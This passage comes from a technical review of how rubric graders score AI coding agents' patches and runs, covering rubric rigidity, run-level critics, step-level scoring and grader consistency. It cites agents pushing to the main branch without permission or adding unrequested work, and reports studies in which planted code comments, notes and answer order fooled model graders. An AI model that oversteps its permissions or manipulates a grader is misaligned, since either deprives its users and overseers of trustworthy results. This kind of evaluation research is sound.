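The harm from an over-specified criterion depends on how the scores are used. If all 16 candidates fail it, they lose the same number of points, so the choice between them doesn't change. But their scores are all too low, which matters for a benchmark average or a cut-off such as 0.7. The criterion harms selection when the candidates take different approaches and the best one doesn't use the approach the agent imagined.

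### Making the criteria less rigid

The simplest remedy is to change the instructions. Gerek and colleagues tell the agent to write criteria that any correct implementation can satisfy, and to name a location only if the issue requires it. They also cap the weight of criteria about added tests or changelog entries at 1. The benefit is hard to see in the results. Reference patches averaged 0.814 on these rubrics and 0.823 on Sonnet 4.5's original ones. The two studies used different versions of the writer and grader, so this isn't a controlled test, but instructions alone don't solve the problem.

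A model can also check each criterion after writing it. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating and refining rubrics, has the model test whether a response could reach the right answer by another valid method and still fail the criterion. If so, the model drops the criterion, lowers its weight or rewrites it to allow the other method.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) replaces that question with an experiment. It takes an answer that violates the criterion, edits it to comply, and asks a model whether the answer improved. In one example, the task was to pick the prime number from four options, and a proposed criterion required at least two reasoning steps. Splitting a sound one-step justification into two didn't improve the answer, so the method rejected the criterion. Editing a compliant answer to violate the criterion would have been misleading, because that edit deleted the whole justification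 and made the answer worse for a different reason. For the matplotlib inset, the same check would start with a working patch that gets its renderer from `ax.figure`, add the assignment to `self.figure`, and test whether the patch improved.

These checks only work if the model can think of a good alternative. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses real attempts instead. Several models try the task, a grader applies the draft rubric to their work, and another agent looks for criteria that fail valid solutions. A repair agent rewrites those criteria, and the grader tries the new rubric. This method would suit code well because best-of-K selection already produces many attempts, but Hasanbeig and colleagues tested it on spreadsheets.

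Their results suggest that the attempts should come from different models. Attempts from three model families led to repairs in 29 of 259 rubrics, and attempts from a single model led to repairs in 30, but only 9 rubrics were repaired in both cases. Reviewer agents examined 19 of the repairs prompted only by the varied attempts, and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. In one kind of harmful repair, the revised rubric accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

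People can also edit the drafts. In a study at Google by Shi and colleagues, developers removed unnecessary constraints from 31 of 50 drafts and loosened 10 that followed the reference fix too closely, although the drafting model had seen that fix. But people often write rubrics that are too rigid, too. In *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled faults in rubrics, mostly for tasks other than coding, and found that 63.2% of the human-written rubrics were too strict or graded the wrong thing, compared with 20.0% of the model-written ones. The two groups came from different datasets, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. Shi and colleagues propose letting reviewers try a rubric on a varied set of patches while they edit it, to see which good patches it would reject.

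## How is an agent's whole run graded?

Most of the rubrics so far grade the patch, but two very different runs can end in the same patch. One agent might go straight to the faulty function, fix it and run the tests. Another might retry the same failed edit a dozen times, push to the main branch after the user told it not to, and never check that the fix works.

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) looked for weak runs among 1,136 that had passed the tests on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Instead of a model grader, it used a program that compares each run with other successful runs on the same task and penalises blind retries and backtracking. It classed 10.7% of the runs as "Lucky Passes", with the share ranging from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. The label is misleading, because it only means that a run scored below a cut-off, and an agent with a low-scoring method might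 still pass the same task every time.

Training is the other reason to grade the whole run. A pass or fail after a hundred steps shows little about which steps helped. Reinforcement learning often compares several attempts at one task, and if they all fail, the tests give the model nothing to learn from. A rubric can still rank the failed attempts by how much progress each one made.

### Critic Rubrics: 24 features of real sessions

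Benchmarks come with tests, but real sessions usually end without a clear verdict. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* uses 38,241 conversations between people and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The researchers split them into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declares the work finished. They could link only 6% of the segments to a pull request with a known outcome. For 4%, they could also calculate code survival:

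$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{lines from the segment that remain in the merged change}}{\text{lines the segment committed}}$$

If an agent commits 100 lines and 80 remain, survival is 0.8. Survival credits the segment that wrote the code, whereas a merge credits every segment behind the pull request equally, including any whose code someone later deleted.

To learn from the other segments, the researchers defined 24 features that a grader can find in the record itself. Thirteen describe faults in the agent's behaviour, nine describe the user's reply after the agent finished, and two describe infrastructure failures. One feature classifies the user's mood as positive, negative or neutral, and the rest are yes-or-no. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 generated patterns that distinguished good runs from bad ones, and experts merged, split and reworded them.

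The table gives six of the features. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher or lower the success rate was when the feature was present. Success means passing the tests on SWE-bench and reaching a real outcome, such as a merge, in the sessions. Differences in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Feature | Example | SWE-bench | Real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood intention | Rewrites a text when the user wanted a summary | −25 | −5 |
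| Insufficient testing | Never checks that a database migration applies | −21 | (−1) |
| Looping | Repeats a failed action three or more times | −20 | +6 |
| Scope creep | Adds a dashboard nobody asked for | (−2) | +4 |
| Risky action | Pushes to the main branch without permission | (+19) | +5 |
| Removal request | The user replies "Undo that migration" | No user | −13 |

To label each segment, o3 read it and the user's next message, if there was one, but not the outcome. Its instructions were to give short quotations as evidence and answer "no" when in doubt. They also distinguished between similar features. "Use DESC not ASC" counts as a correction, because the agent had the right goal and got a detail wrong, while "That's not what I meant" counts as a clarification.

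The researchers then trained a critic, a small model based on Qwen3-4B, to predict both the features and success from the record. It learned to predict the features from every segment, and success from the few segments with known outcomes. The critic takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 for o3. It predicted o3's labels for the agent's faults with an average AUROC of 0.78, but people had not checked those labels, so this doesn't show that they were right.

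### What the critic's gains mean

The researchers tested the critic on SWE-bench Verified, with four attempts per task by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. On 148 tasks, some attempts passed and others failed. Picking an attempt at random solved 57.9% of these tasks, and letting the critic pick solved 73.8%, a gain of 15.9 points. A critic trained only on outcomes reached 63.6%. Over all 500 tasks, the gain is only about 4.7 points (15.9 × 148/500), because all attempts at the other tasks had the same result.

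The gain also shrinks when all the attempts come from one model. When choosing among four attempts, the critic beat random choice by 3.9 points for Sonnet alone, 2.6 for Opus alone, and 14.8 when the attempts came from both models. Much of the headline figure may therefore come from recognising which model produced a run, so someone who runs the same model eight times will probably gain less. The features did make the critic more robust, since the version trained on outcomes alone was 8.1 points worse than random choice on Opus's attempts.

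The critic can also reduce the number of attempts through early stopping. The agent makes one attempt at a time, up to eight, and stops at the first that scores above 0.5. The reported gain over random choice is 17.7 points with an average of 1.35 attempts, 83% fewer than eight. But the critic trained on outcomes alone gained 19.1 points with 1.76 attempts, so the features reduced the number of attempts without improving the result. The measure also seems to overstate how well a critic chooses, because a critic trained only on benchmark runs gained 12.9 points on it even though its best-of-8 choices were 12.3 points worse than random.

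That benchmark-trained critic was no better than chance at predicting code survival in real sessions, with an AUROC of 0.45. Training on real sessions raised the AUROC to 0.65 without the features and 0.69 with them. When the target was merges instead, adding the features lowered the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.58. These results therefore support collecting real sessions more strongly than using these particular features.

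### SWE-TRACE: rules written for one task

The OpenHands features are the same for every task. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, instead train a rubric agent to write rules for each issue. The work comes from vivo, a Chinese phone maker. The rules cover four things:

- where to look, such as the files and functions likely to matter;
- what to edit, and what the edit must preserve;
- how to work, for example finding the fault before editing and then verifying the fix, without repeating checks that tell the agent nothing;
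- how many steps the run should reasonably take.

A separate model reads the finished run and gives it a score $s$ between 0 and 1. It was trained on pairs of runs. In some pairs, one run had passed the tests and the other had failed. In others, both runs were plausible, and another model, MiniMax 2.5, chose the better one under the rubric. Han and colleagues call the scorer a process reward model. That term usually means a model that scores each step, but in training theirs scores only whole runs.

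The reward combines this score with the test result $e$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

$$R = \gamma e + (1-\gamma)s, \qquad \tfrac12 < \gamma < 1$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.7, failing runs earn at most 0.3 and passing runs at least 0.7. Every passing run therefore scores higher than every failing run, whatever their rubric scores, but the rubric still ranks the runs within each group.

Han and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models to imitate successful runs with the wasted steps removed. They then compared reinforcement learning with and without the rubric score. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

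| Stage | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 37.8% | 59.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, tests only | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, tests and rubric | 38.9% | 63.5% |
| The same model with guided search | 40.7% | 71.2% |

Compared with training on tests alone, the rubric added 2.7 and 2.4 points and cut tokens per issue by about 10%. The score gains amount to only 12 to 14 tasks out of 500, so chance could explain much of them. For the smaller model, most of the gain reflects the fact that training on tests alone made it worse than it had been after imitation.

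In guided search, the model proposes several actions at each step, the scorer rates them, and the agent carries out only the highest-rated one. On the 30B model, this did slightly better than making several full attempts and choosing among them (71.2% against 69.9%), and took 36.5 minutes per issue instead of 63.8. Han and colleagues write that the rubric agent works "without knowing the answer", but in the paper's formulas it receives the task's test suite during search as well as in training. If that suite includes the benchmark's hidden tests, the search results are too high, so this needs clearing up before anyone relies on them.

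### Grading each step on four criteria

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, apply a rubric while the run is still in progress. At each step, the agent proposes three or five possible actions. A model grader gives each action 0–4 points on four criteria, each worth 25%:

| Criterion | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Workflow | The action carries out the next missing step of a prescribed procedure |
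| Information gain | It is likely to reveal the cause or advance the fix |
| Strategic value | It uses earlier findings to narrow down the possibilities |
| Error control | It avoids mistakes, noise and repetition |

The agent carries out the action with the highest score. If the finished run passes the tests, the researchers add it to a training set, and otherwise they discard it. They collected 500 runs this way and trained a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model to imitate them. The rubric therefore affects which examples the model is trained on, but it is not used as a reward.

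The model solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified before this training. Training on runs chosen by tests alone raised this to 36.6%. Rubric selection raised it to 39.3% with three candidate actions per step and 42.6% with five. The model also made fewer avoidable mistakes, such as trying to open a file that doesn't exist. With five candidates, these mistakes occurred in 27.8% of runs, compared with 32.7% with tests alone, and the average run length fell from 35.2 turns to 32.0.

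In a variant, the grader compared pairs of longer stretches, which gave 40.5% with five steps per stretch and 40.2% with seven. Huang and colleagues suggest that longer stretches suit weaker graders, because the difference between two single actions is often too small to judge. But bad habits can persist within a stretch.

They also repeated the experiment with a stronger starting model that solved 48.0% of the tasks, compared with the grader's 43%. Training it on runs chosen by tests alone lowered its solve rate to 46.8%, while using the rubric to choose runs raised it to 50.6%. They conclude that a grader can help a model that solves the tasks better than the grader does.

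But the grader had the reference patch, so it could steer the agent towards the right file even if the rubric contributed nothing. The tests-only baseline had no such help. Huang and colleagues didn't test the patch and the rubric separately, so the gain of up to six points can only be attributed to the two together.

### Predicting the result before the run ends

Full runs are expensive, and many are doomed early because the agent has settled on the wrong cause. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, try to predict whether an unfinished run will succeed. Their method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), works like this:

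1. The agent produces eight continuations from the same start, each 20 steps long.
2. A model compares them and writes a weighted rubric about the differences that seem to matter. It also receives lessons from other tasks on which the grader had ranked runs wrongly.
3. The grader scores every continuation on that rubric and cites evidence from the record. If there are ties, the model writes further criteria to break them.
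4. The search drops continuations that score worse than their starting point, extends several of the best, and repeats the process.
5. After the last round, the agent finishes the run with the highest score.

The criteria can be very specific. In one Django task, a check counts only if the agent ran it against the edited code, not against a toy object or another installed version.

Yao and colleagues tested CER with two open models, which also wrote the rubrics and did the grading. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved with eight candidates.

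| Method | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| OpenHands' features as a grading prompt | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 62.8% | 65.6% |
| Rubrics written after comparing full runs | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| CER, grading up to step 20 | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| CER, grading up to step 60 | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% |

The OpenHands features were no better than random choice when a model applied them as a list. This test left out the trained critic, so it doesn't contradict the OpenHands results, but it suggests that the training matters more than the list. With Agentic Rubrics, more than one run tied for the top score on 57% of tasks with Nemotron and 89% with Qwen. Its rubric writer never sees the runs, so it can't aim its criteria at the differences between them. The models writing rubrics in this test were also weaker than the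 Claude model in the original study, and Raghavendra and colleagues found that weak models write poor rubrics. In a 100-task experiment, CER lost 3 to 4 points on average when it graded each continuation separately.

With Nemotron, the 20-step version beat the best competing method while using 15.3% of the tokens. However, CER also extends promising starts, while the other methods only choose among eight independent runs. Many runs had also ended before the later cut-offs. On tasks where every run was still unfinished at step 20, CER beat the full-run rubrics by 1.8 points with Nemotron and trailed them by 1.1 with Qwen. More than half of the retrieved lessons came from other tasks in the same repository, so CER may do worse on an unfamiliar project.

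Yao and colleagues also used early scores to train a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a rubric for each training task by comparing old runs with known test results. During training, runs stopped after 40 steps and a cheaper model graded them. The trained model solved 51.6% of held-out tasks, compared with 49.7% after training on full runs and tests, and 44.5% before either kind of training. Training on the early scores used 52.7% fewer tokens than training on full runs and tests, not counting the tokens used to produce the old runs and prepare the rubrics. The published error margins cover variation in testing but not between training runs, so the 1.9-point lead is uncertain, and the evidence for the token saving is stronger.

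The early scores differ considerably from the test results. When two runs got different test rewards, the rubric scored the one with the higher reward above the other only 60.9% of the time, counting ties as errors. Part of the benefit probably comes from having more comparisons to learn from. The tests gave every attempt the same reward in about a third of the groups, while the rubric grader set aside about a tenth of the groups as too similar.

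The scores also depend heavily on how many steps the run has taken. In a separate check on 500 Nemotron runs, the average score rose from 0.43 at step 10 to 0.85 at step 100, although the share of runs that would eventually succeed was the same. CER can therefore compare runs at the same step but can't measure one run's progress over time. The share of the reference patch's files that an agent had touched was a weak predictor of success, with an AUROC of at most 0.608. This is a reason not to give much weight to rules about where an agent should look, such as SWE-TRACE's.

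### Do process criteria punish unusual routes?

Someone writing a rubric for the run can easily turn their own working habits into requirements. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that checking for a fixed sequence of steps is too rigid, because agents "regularly find valid approaches that eval designers didn't anticipate". It says grading what the agent produced is often better. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks.

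Huang and colleagues' workflow criterion, the clearest example of the problem, prescribes seven steps in order: run the existing tests, inspect the relevant files, write a script that reproduces the bug, edit the code, rerun the tests and the script, write broader tests, and summarise the changes. The grader must strongly favour running tests and writing the script if the agent hasn't yet done so.

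Strong agents don't all write new test files. Chen, Peng and colleagues counted these files in runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified (*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, 2026). GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and wrote new test files on 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them on 97.6%. A criterion requiring a new test file would have failed GPT-5.2, the stronger of the two, on almost every task.

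A comparison between models can't show whether writing tests helps a given model, so Chen and colleagues also used prompts to encourage or discourage new test files in four models. This changed the models' behaviour on 37–93% of tasks. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is good evidence against requiring new test files to help agents solve tasks, though a project may still want the tests for their own sake. It is weaker evidence about verification in general, because an agent can run existing tests or try the code without creating a file.

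Other evidence also suggests that process and success are only weakly linked. *RigorBench* (2026) scores agents on seven aspects of engineering discipline, but within a single harness it found no significant correlation across tasks between those scores and outcomes. In the OpenHands sessions, looping, scope creep and risky actions were associated with slightly more success. They probably don't cause it, since longer and more ambitious jobs offer more opportunities for all three. But a critic trained only on outcomes could learn to treat them as good signs.

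Agreement with people doesn't prove that the grades are right either. *ClawTrack* (2026), which covers agents of many kinds, has a model grade each turn on whether the agent pursues the right sub-goal, avoids redundant work, uses the evidence and verifies its results. The grades matched human ones closely, with a kappa of 0.851. That shows the model finds the same faults as people do, but people may prefer a way of working just because it is familiar.

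Deriving the standard from several successful runs leaves room for unusual routes. Sahoo and colleagues merge at least five passing runs into a branching map of the task, so an agent can follow any known route or switch between routes where they meet. But 65% of the score behind their "Lucky" label measures resemblance to those earlier runs, so an agent that finds a new and better solution will lose points. CER's rubrics are more flexible because they start from the candidates themselves, but the model that writes them can still wrongly treat an unfamiliar approach as a poor one. SWE-TRACE's reward limits the penalty for unusual routes, since an unusual success always earns more than a conventional failure, though it can earn less than a conventional success.

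The objection is strongest against criteria that prescribe a method. It hardly applies to criteria that penalise pushing to the main branch without permission or ignoring an explicit instruction, because those actions are wrong however good the patch is. Wasted effort also matters, and a program can count steps and tokens without favouring any style. For verification, "obtained evidence that the fix works" is a better criterion than "wrote a reproduction script", because it states the purpose and leaves the method open. Such criteria should apply to the agent's actions, since penalising its written reasoning could teach it to hide its shortcuts.

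Trajectories can also be useful without a score. In *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance*, Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues (2026) propose using trajectories to find the decisions that most need a reviewer's attention, such as an assumption the agent made without telling anyone. They caution that a trajectory alone can't show that a decision was justified.

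## How consistent are model graders?

A model grader may score the same patch differently the second time, and a model that writes a second rubric for the same task will choose some different criteria. Gerek and colleagues at the software analytics company Faros AI measured both effects. They scored 7,291 patches that fifteen agents had submitted to SWE-bench Verified between June 2024 and December 2025, and compared the scores with the published test results.

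### Two places where a score can go wrong

Their system is a version of Agentic Rubrics in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the rubrics and GPT-5.4, with its reasoning turned off, marks the patches. Besides asking for criteria that any correct solution can meet, Gerek and colleagues tied the length of the rubric to the size of the task. If the human fix changed $L$ lines, the agent aims for

$$N = \min\left(60,\ \text{round}\left(8 + \tfrac{L}{12}\right)\right)$$

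criteria. The median fix changed 7 lines, which gives 9 criteria, and a 120-line fix would give 18. The agent learns nothing else about the fix, but a team that wanted to grade work nobody had done before would need a different rule.

They also used a program, GEPA, to improve the instructions for writing rubrics. GEPA tries out a prompt, has a model describe what went wrong, and proposes a revision. It produced 16 versions using 185 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and the researchers kept the one that did best on a validation set. Oddly, the search counted a failing patch as correctly graded whenever its score was below 1, so 0.95 was as good as 0.1. It therefore did nothing to encourage sensible partial scores, which the study goes on to test.

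To see where errors come from, imagine that a maintainer could list every requirement of a task and give each one a weight. Let $S^*$ be the share of that full list that a patch meets, $P$ the score a perfect grader would give using the actual rubric, and $S$ the reported score. Then

$$S - S^* = (P - S^*) + (S - P).$$

The first bracket is the error from the choice of criteria, which can leave out real requirements or include things the task doesn't need. The second is the error from the grader's verdicts. In the parser example, failing to include a criterion about whether the patch keeps the public interface would be an error of the first kind, and wrongly deciding that patch A changed the interface would be an error of the second.

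### What happens when the grading is repeated

For the repeatability tests, Gerek and colleagues took 100 tasks and four patches for each: the reference patch and the lowest-, middle- and highest-scoring submissions. GPT-5.4 graded each patch five times against the same rubric. Claude also wrote three separate rubrics per task, and GPT-5.4 graded the patches five times against each. (Of the 100 tasks, 44 came from Sphinx, so the sample doesn't represent the whole benchmark.)

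| | Same rubric, no reasoning | Same rubric, medium reasoning | Newly written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| Verdicts that varied over five runs | 4.8% | 6.9% | – |
| Agreement on order (Kendall's tau) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.73–0.75 |
| Tasks with all four patches in the same order | 63% | 57% | 33–37% |

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then

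$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. The study uses a variant that adjusts for ties. Four patches form six pairs, so one swapped pair gives a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A tau of 0.96 therefore corresponds to about one swapped pair in every eight tasks, and 0.74 to about six.

Rewriting the rubric changed the scores about four times as much as regrading with the same rubric did. A study that repeats only the grading will therefore greatly overstate the method's stability. The effect largely averages out over many tasks. The mean within-task AUROC stayed between 0.818 and 0.842 across the three sets of rubrics, so a benchmark average can be fairly stable even when the ranking of patches for a single task is not.

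Letting the grader reason made it less repeatable and used about ten times as many output tokens. It also moved the five-run average score by more than 0.10 for 107 of the 400 patches. The researchers kept reasoning off for repeatability, but they did not test which setting was more accurate. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence in favour of reasoning. It had 26 models choose between a program that passed its tests and one that failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, was right 82% of the time across three kinds of task. Models that didn't reason at length were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These were different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but a grader that varies more can still be right more often.

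### Two patches 0.05 apart

If two patches for one task score 0.80 and 0.85, the whole gap could come from one minor criterion. In one of the study's published rubrics, where the weights add up to 21, a nice-to-have criterion is worth 1/21, or 0.048, and a must-have criterion is worth 0.14.

The last column gives a rough estimate, based on the standard deviations, of how often two equally good patches would score at least 0.05 apart by chance. If each score has an error of $\sigma$, the difference between two scores has an error of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$.

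| How the patches were scored | Error in one score | Error in the difference | Gap of 0.05 or more by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rubric, scores from 0.8 to 1 | 0.012 | 0.017 | under 1% |
| Same rubric, average patch | 0.020 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Same rubric, scores from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.034 | 0.048 | 30% |
| Different rubrics for the same task | 0.081 | 0.115 | 66% |

These estimates assume independent, bell-shaped errors. But 275 of the 400 patches got exactly the same score in all five runs while others' scores varied a lot, so the table is only a guide. Still, it shows that a gap between 0.80 and 0.85 probably reflects a real difference in the grader's assessment of the patches if both scores come from the same rubric, though the gap is meaningless across different rubrics.

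Even a repeatable gap in scores may only reflect which criteria the agent happened to write. When Gerek and colleagues compared all the submissions for these tasks, Kendall's tau between the rankings from two sets of rubrics was about 0.67, so roughly one pair in six changed order. Pairs with close scores will change order more often. Someone choosing between patches 0.05 apart should treat them as tied unless the same patch also scores higher under a second rubric.

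### Agreement with the tests

Consistent scores can still be uninformative, as when a grader gives every patch 0.8, so they also need an outside check. Gerek and colleagues compared the rubric scores with the results of the benchmark's tests. In 400 of the 500 tasks, some patches passed and others failed. The mean AUROC within those tasks was 0.826, which means that when a passing patch was paired with a failing one, the rubrics scored the passing patch higher about five times in six. The rubrics separated passing from failing patches perfectly on 27% of these tasks and did no better than chance on 9%. The integrity criteria alone did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.583.

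Tuning the prompt on some of the same tasks doesn't seem to have inflated the result, since the AUROC was higher on tasks not used for tuning (0.838) than on those used for it (0.760). It is harder to rule out that the model had memorised the published fixes. The rubrics separated passing patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.872 when the passing patches resembled the human fix and 0.763 when their code was different, so the method also works for other solutions, but less reliably.

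An AUROC computed within tasks can differ a lot from one that pools the patches of all tasks. Suppose two tasks each have one good patch and one bad patch. The first task has a harsh rubric, and its patches score 0.6 and 0.4. The second has a generous rubric, and its patches score 0.95 and 0.7. The good patch scores higher in both tasks, so the within-task AUROC is 1. After pooling, the good patch at 0.6 ranks below the bad one at 0.7, and the AUROC drops to 0.75.

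Pooling patches across tasks can also make a grader look better than it is. Suppose a grader gives every patch 0.9 on an easy task, where two patches are good and one is bad, and 0.4 on a hard task, where one is good and two are bad. Within each task, good and bad patches get the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. The pooled AUROC is 0.67, only because the easy task has both higher scores and more good patches.

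Passing patches averaged 0.836 and failing ones 0.513. Gerek and colleagues use these averages to identify the clearest disagreements between the grader and the tests. They count a grade as lenient when a failing patch scores at least 0.836, which happened with 17.9% of failing patches, and as strict when a passing patch scores 0.513 or less, which happened with 7.8% of passing patches. Neither figure is an error rate, because the tests could be wrong. But 9.4% of the reference patches scored below 0.5, which shows that harsh scores for sound patches aren't rare.

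The scores are also informative for patches that fail. Ranking the fifteen agents by the average score of their failing patches alone gave nearly the same order as ranking them by tasks solved, with a rank correlation of 0.968, where 1 means identical rankings. Failing patches that passed some of the tests they were meant to fix averaged 0.719, compared with 0.474 for those that passed none.

Passing patches scored 0.480 higher than failing ones on average for the weakest agent, but only 0.062 higher for the strongest, which was built on Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the strongest agent's failures were near misses, and faulty tests may explain others. But about 70% of its failing patches passed none of the target tests, and for those patches the test records can't show whether the high scores were deserved. Perhaps stronger agents write code whose faults are harder to see by reading. Agents have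 improved a great deal since, so the results for the strongest agent matter most for current use of the method.

### Four disagreements examined

Gerek and colleagues looked closely at four tasks where scores didn't match test results or equivalent patches got different scores. The cases show how disagreements arise but not how common each kind is.

In one Django task, a form crashed when the user entered an enormous year. Thirteen of the fifteen agents made the code that already handled other invalid dates catch this error too, so the form returned the numbers as typed. Nine of those thirteen changed nothing else and scored 1.0 on the rubric, but all fifteen agents failed the tests, which require the exact text "0-0-0" even though it isn't in the issue. The rubric was right in this case, and the nine patches count as cases of leniency only because the tests were too narrow.

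Another Django task was to stop a model's default sort order from affecting how the database groups its results. One patch passed the tests but also stopped an explicitly requested sort order from affecting the grouping. It scored 0.083. The patch deserved to lose some points, and one of the ten criteria correctly covered this fault, but most of the penalty was a mistake. The grader failed the patch on three criteria that it arguably met, and two more could only be met by using the mechanism of the human fix. Marking the three as met would raise the score to 9/24, or 0.375, and then also dropping the other two would raise it to 9/18, or 0.5.

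The third patch, for the astronomy library Astropy, scored 0.943 even though it contained a stray fragment of a function definition that prevented Python from importing the file. The bad line was visible in the patch, but no criterion covered whether the code was valid, and the grader marked every runtime criterion as met. A syntax check would have caught the error without running the project.

The last case is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the small standard deviation for regrading. The task was to change Django's default permissions for uploaded files, which takes one line, and twelve agents made the same effective change. Four of the criteria depended only on that line, so all twelve patches should have received the same marks on them. The grader passed five patches on all four criteria and failed the other seven on all four. Among four patches that changed nothing else, three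 scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24, a gap 26 times the average standard deviation. One misreading can therefore make several verdicts wrong at once.

### How SWE Atlas checked its grader

In SWE Atlas, the criteria come from experts, so most of the remaining uncertainty is in the grader. Raghavendra and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 grade the same responses and compared 1,306 verdicts. Agreement between pairs of graders (Cohen's kappa) was 0.74 to 0.84. If about half of the criteria were met, a kappa of 0.74 would mean that two graders disagreed on 13% of all criteria. A different verdict on one must-have criterion can change the result of a task, so the researchers advise benchmark users to keep the grader version fixed and to compare models only under the same version.

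A single grader was much steadier. In SWE Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers five times each, and its verdicts were unanimous on 99.2% of 510 criteria, compared with 95.2% for GPT-5.4 in Faros AI's test. These figures don't show which model is more consistent, because the SWE Atlas grader judged written answers to questions about a codebase rather than patches, and it saw one criterion at a time, while GPT-5.4 marked the whole list at once.

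Raghavendra and colleagues also compared 200 verdicts with human ones, this time across all three kinds of work. Kappa was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Opus 4.5, which they then used for the benchmark. This is good evidence that the grader applies a given criterion much as a person would, but not that the criterion belongs in the rubric, because the people and the models worked from the same list of criteria.

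### Order, ties and harmless rewrites

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much a grader's choice between two programs depends on their order. They showed the graders each pair in both orders, and accuracy changed by up to 14% depending on whether the correct program came first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favour the second program, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected by order.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that accuracy measures that treat answer order differently gave results 8–24% apart for general models and 10–45% apart for models trained specifically as judges. Reward models, which score each answer separately, had no such gap, but they were consistently worse at predicting which answer people preferred.

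Scoring patches separately can produce ties. When Jiang and colleagues asked ten models to rate each program from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied. Qwen3-32B, for instance, rated the correct program higher in 39% of pairs, lower in 11%, and the same in 49%. If its ties were broken at random, it would be right about 64% of the time, whereas it was right 75% of the time when it compared the programs directly. A rubric with ten weighted criteria allows many more scores than a five-point scale, but ties still occur, as they did in the CER experiments.

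Graders also respond to information unrelated to the code's behaviour. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) used the same pairs of programs and added a note about each one to the prompt. On repair tasks, a small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the correct program 74% of the time when it came first. A note calling that program a refined revision raised this to 84%. When the correct program came second and the note described the wrong one, accuracy fell from 80% to 68%.

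Such small models are weak graders. Zhao and colleagues report that a general-purpose Qwen model gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs. But a commercial GPT model was vulnerable too, and its accuracy on test-writing tasks fell from 77% to 63% after a note about the correct answer's rich formatting and trivia.

Changes inside the code can have the same effect. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) added comments, renamed variables or inserted unused functions without changing what the programs did. After they added comments that misdescribed the task, GPT-4o recognised only 60% of correct Java programs as correct, down from 87%. When they added a comment saying "Correct code", Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught only 64% of faulty C++ programs, down from 79%. Asking the models to write test cases before grading didn't solve the problem.

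Some of this matters less for a quality rubric than for a verdict on correctness. A misleading comment is a fault, and a maintainer might well reject a patch because of it, but it should lower the patch's score for documentation, not for correctness. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

### What can make grading more reliable?

For graders that compare patches, the simplest remedy is to grade each pair in both orders and accept a preference only if it is the same both times. This doubles the number of gradings but shows which verdicts change with the order. Leaving out the agent's own description of its work also removes some of the cues that Zhao and colleagues tested, though comments in the code remain.

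Many systems try to give the grader smaller decisions. Rao and Callison-Burch send each criterion to the grader in a separate call, so that one answer can't influence the next. Separate calls might have limited the damage in the file-permissions case, where four verdicts changed together. In other fields, however, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five grading methods with expert grades on essays, biology and AI safety tasks, and found that splitting a rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than giving the grader the whole rubric at once. The result may not carry over to code, because Dev, Paskov and colleagues were trying to reproduce one overall grade, whereas a code rubric also needs each verdict to be right. It is still a good reason to test whether splitting the rubric helps when grading patches.

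Repeated grading reduces only random error. At half a cent per call, grading a patch five times costs about 2.5 cents, and averaging the scores would cut the typical random error from 0.020 to about 0.009. But the error of 0.081 from rewriting the rubric would remain. Averaging over three rubrics would reduce that to about 0.047 for 75 cents per task, and reducing it to 0.020 would take about 16 rubrics, or $4. Money for extra reliability is therefore better spent on a second rubric than on a second grading. The estimates for multiple rubrics assume that the rubrics' errors are independent, and averaging can't correct for a requirement that every rubric overlooks.

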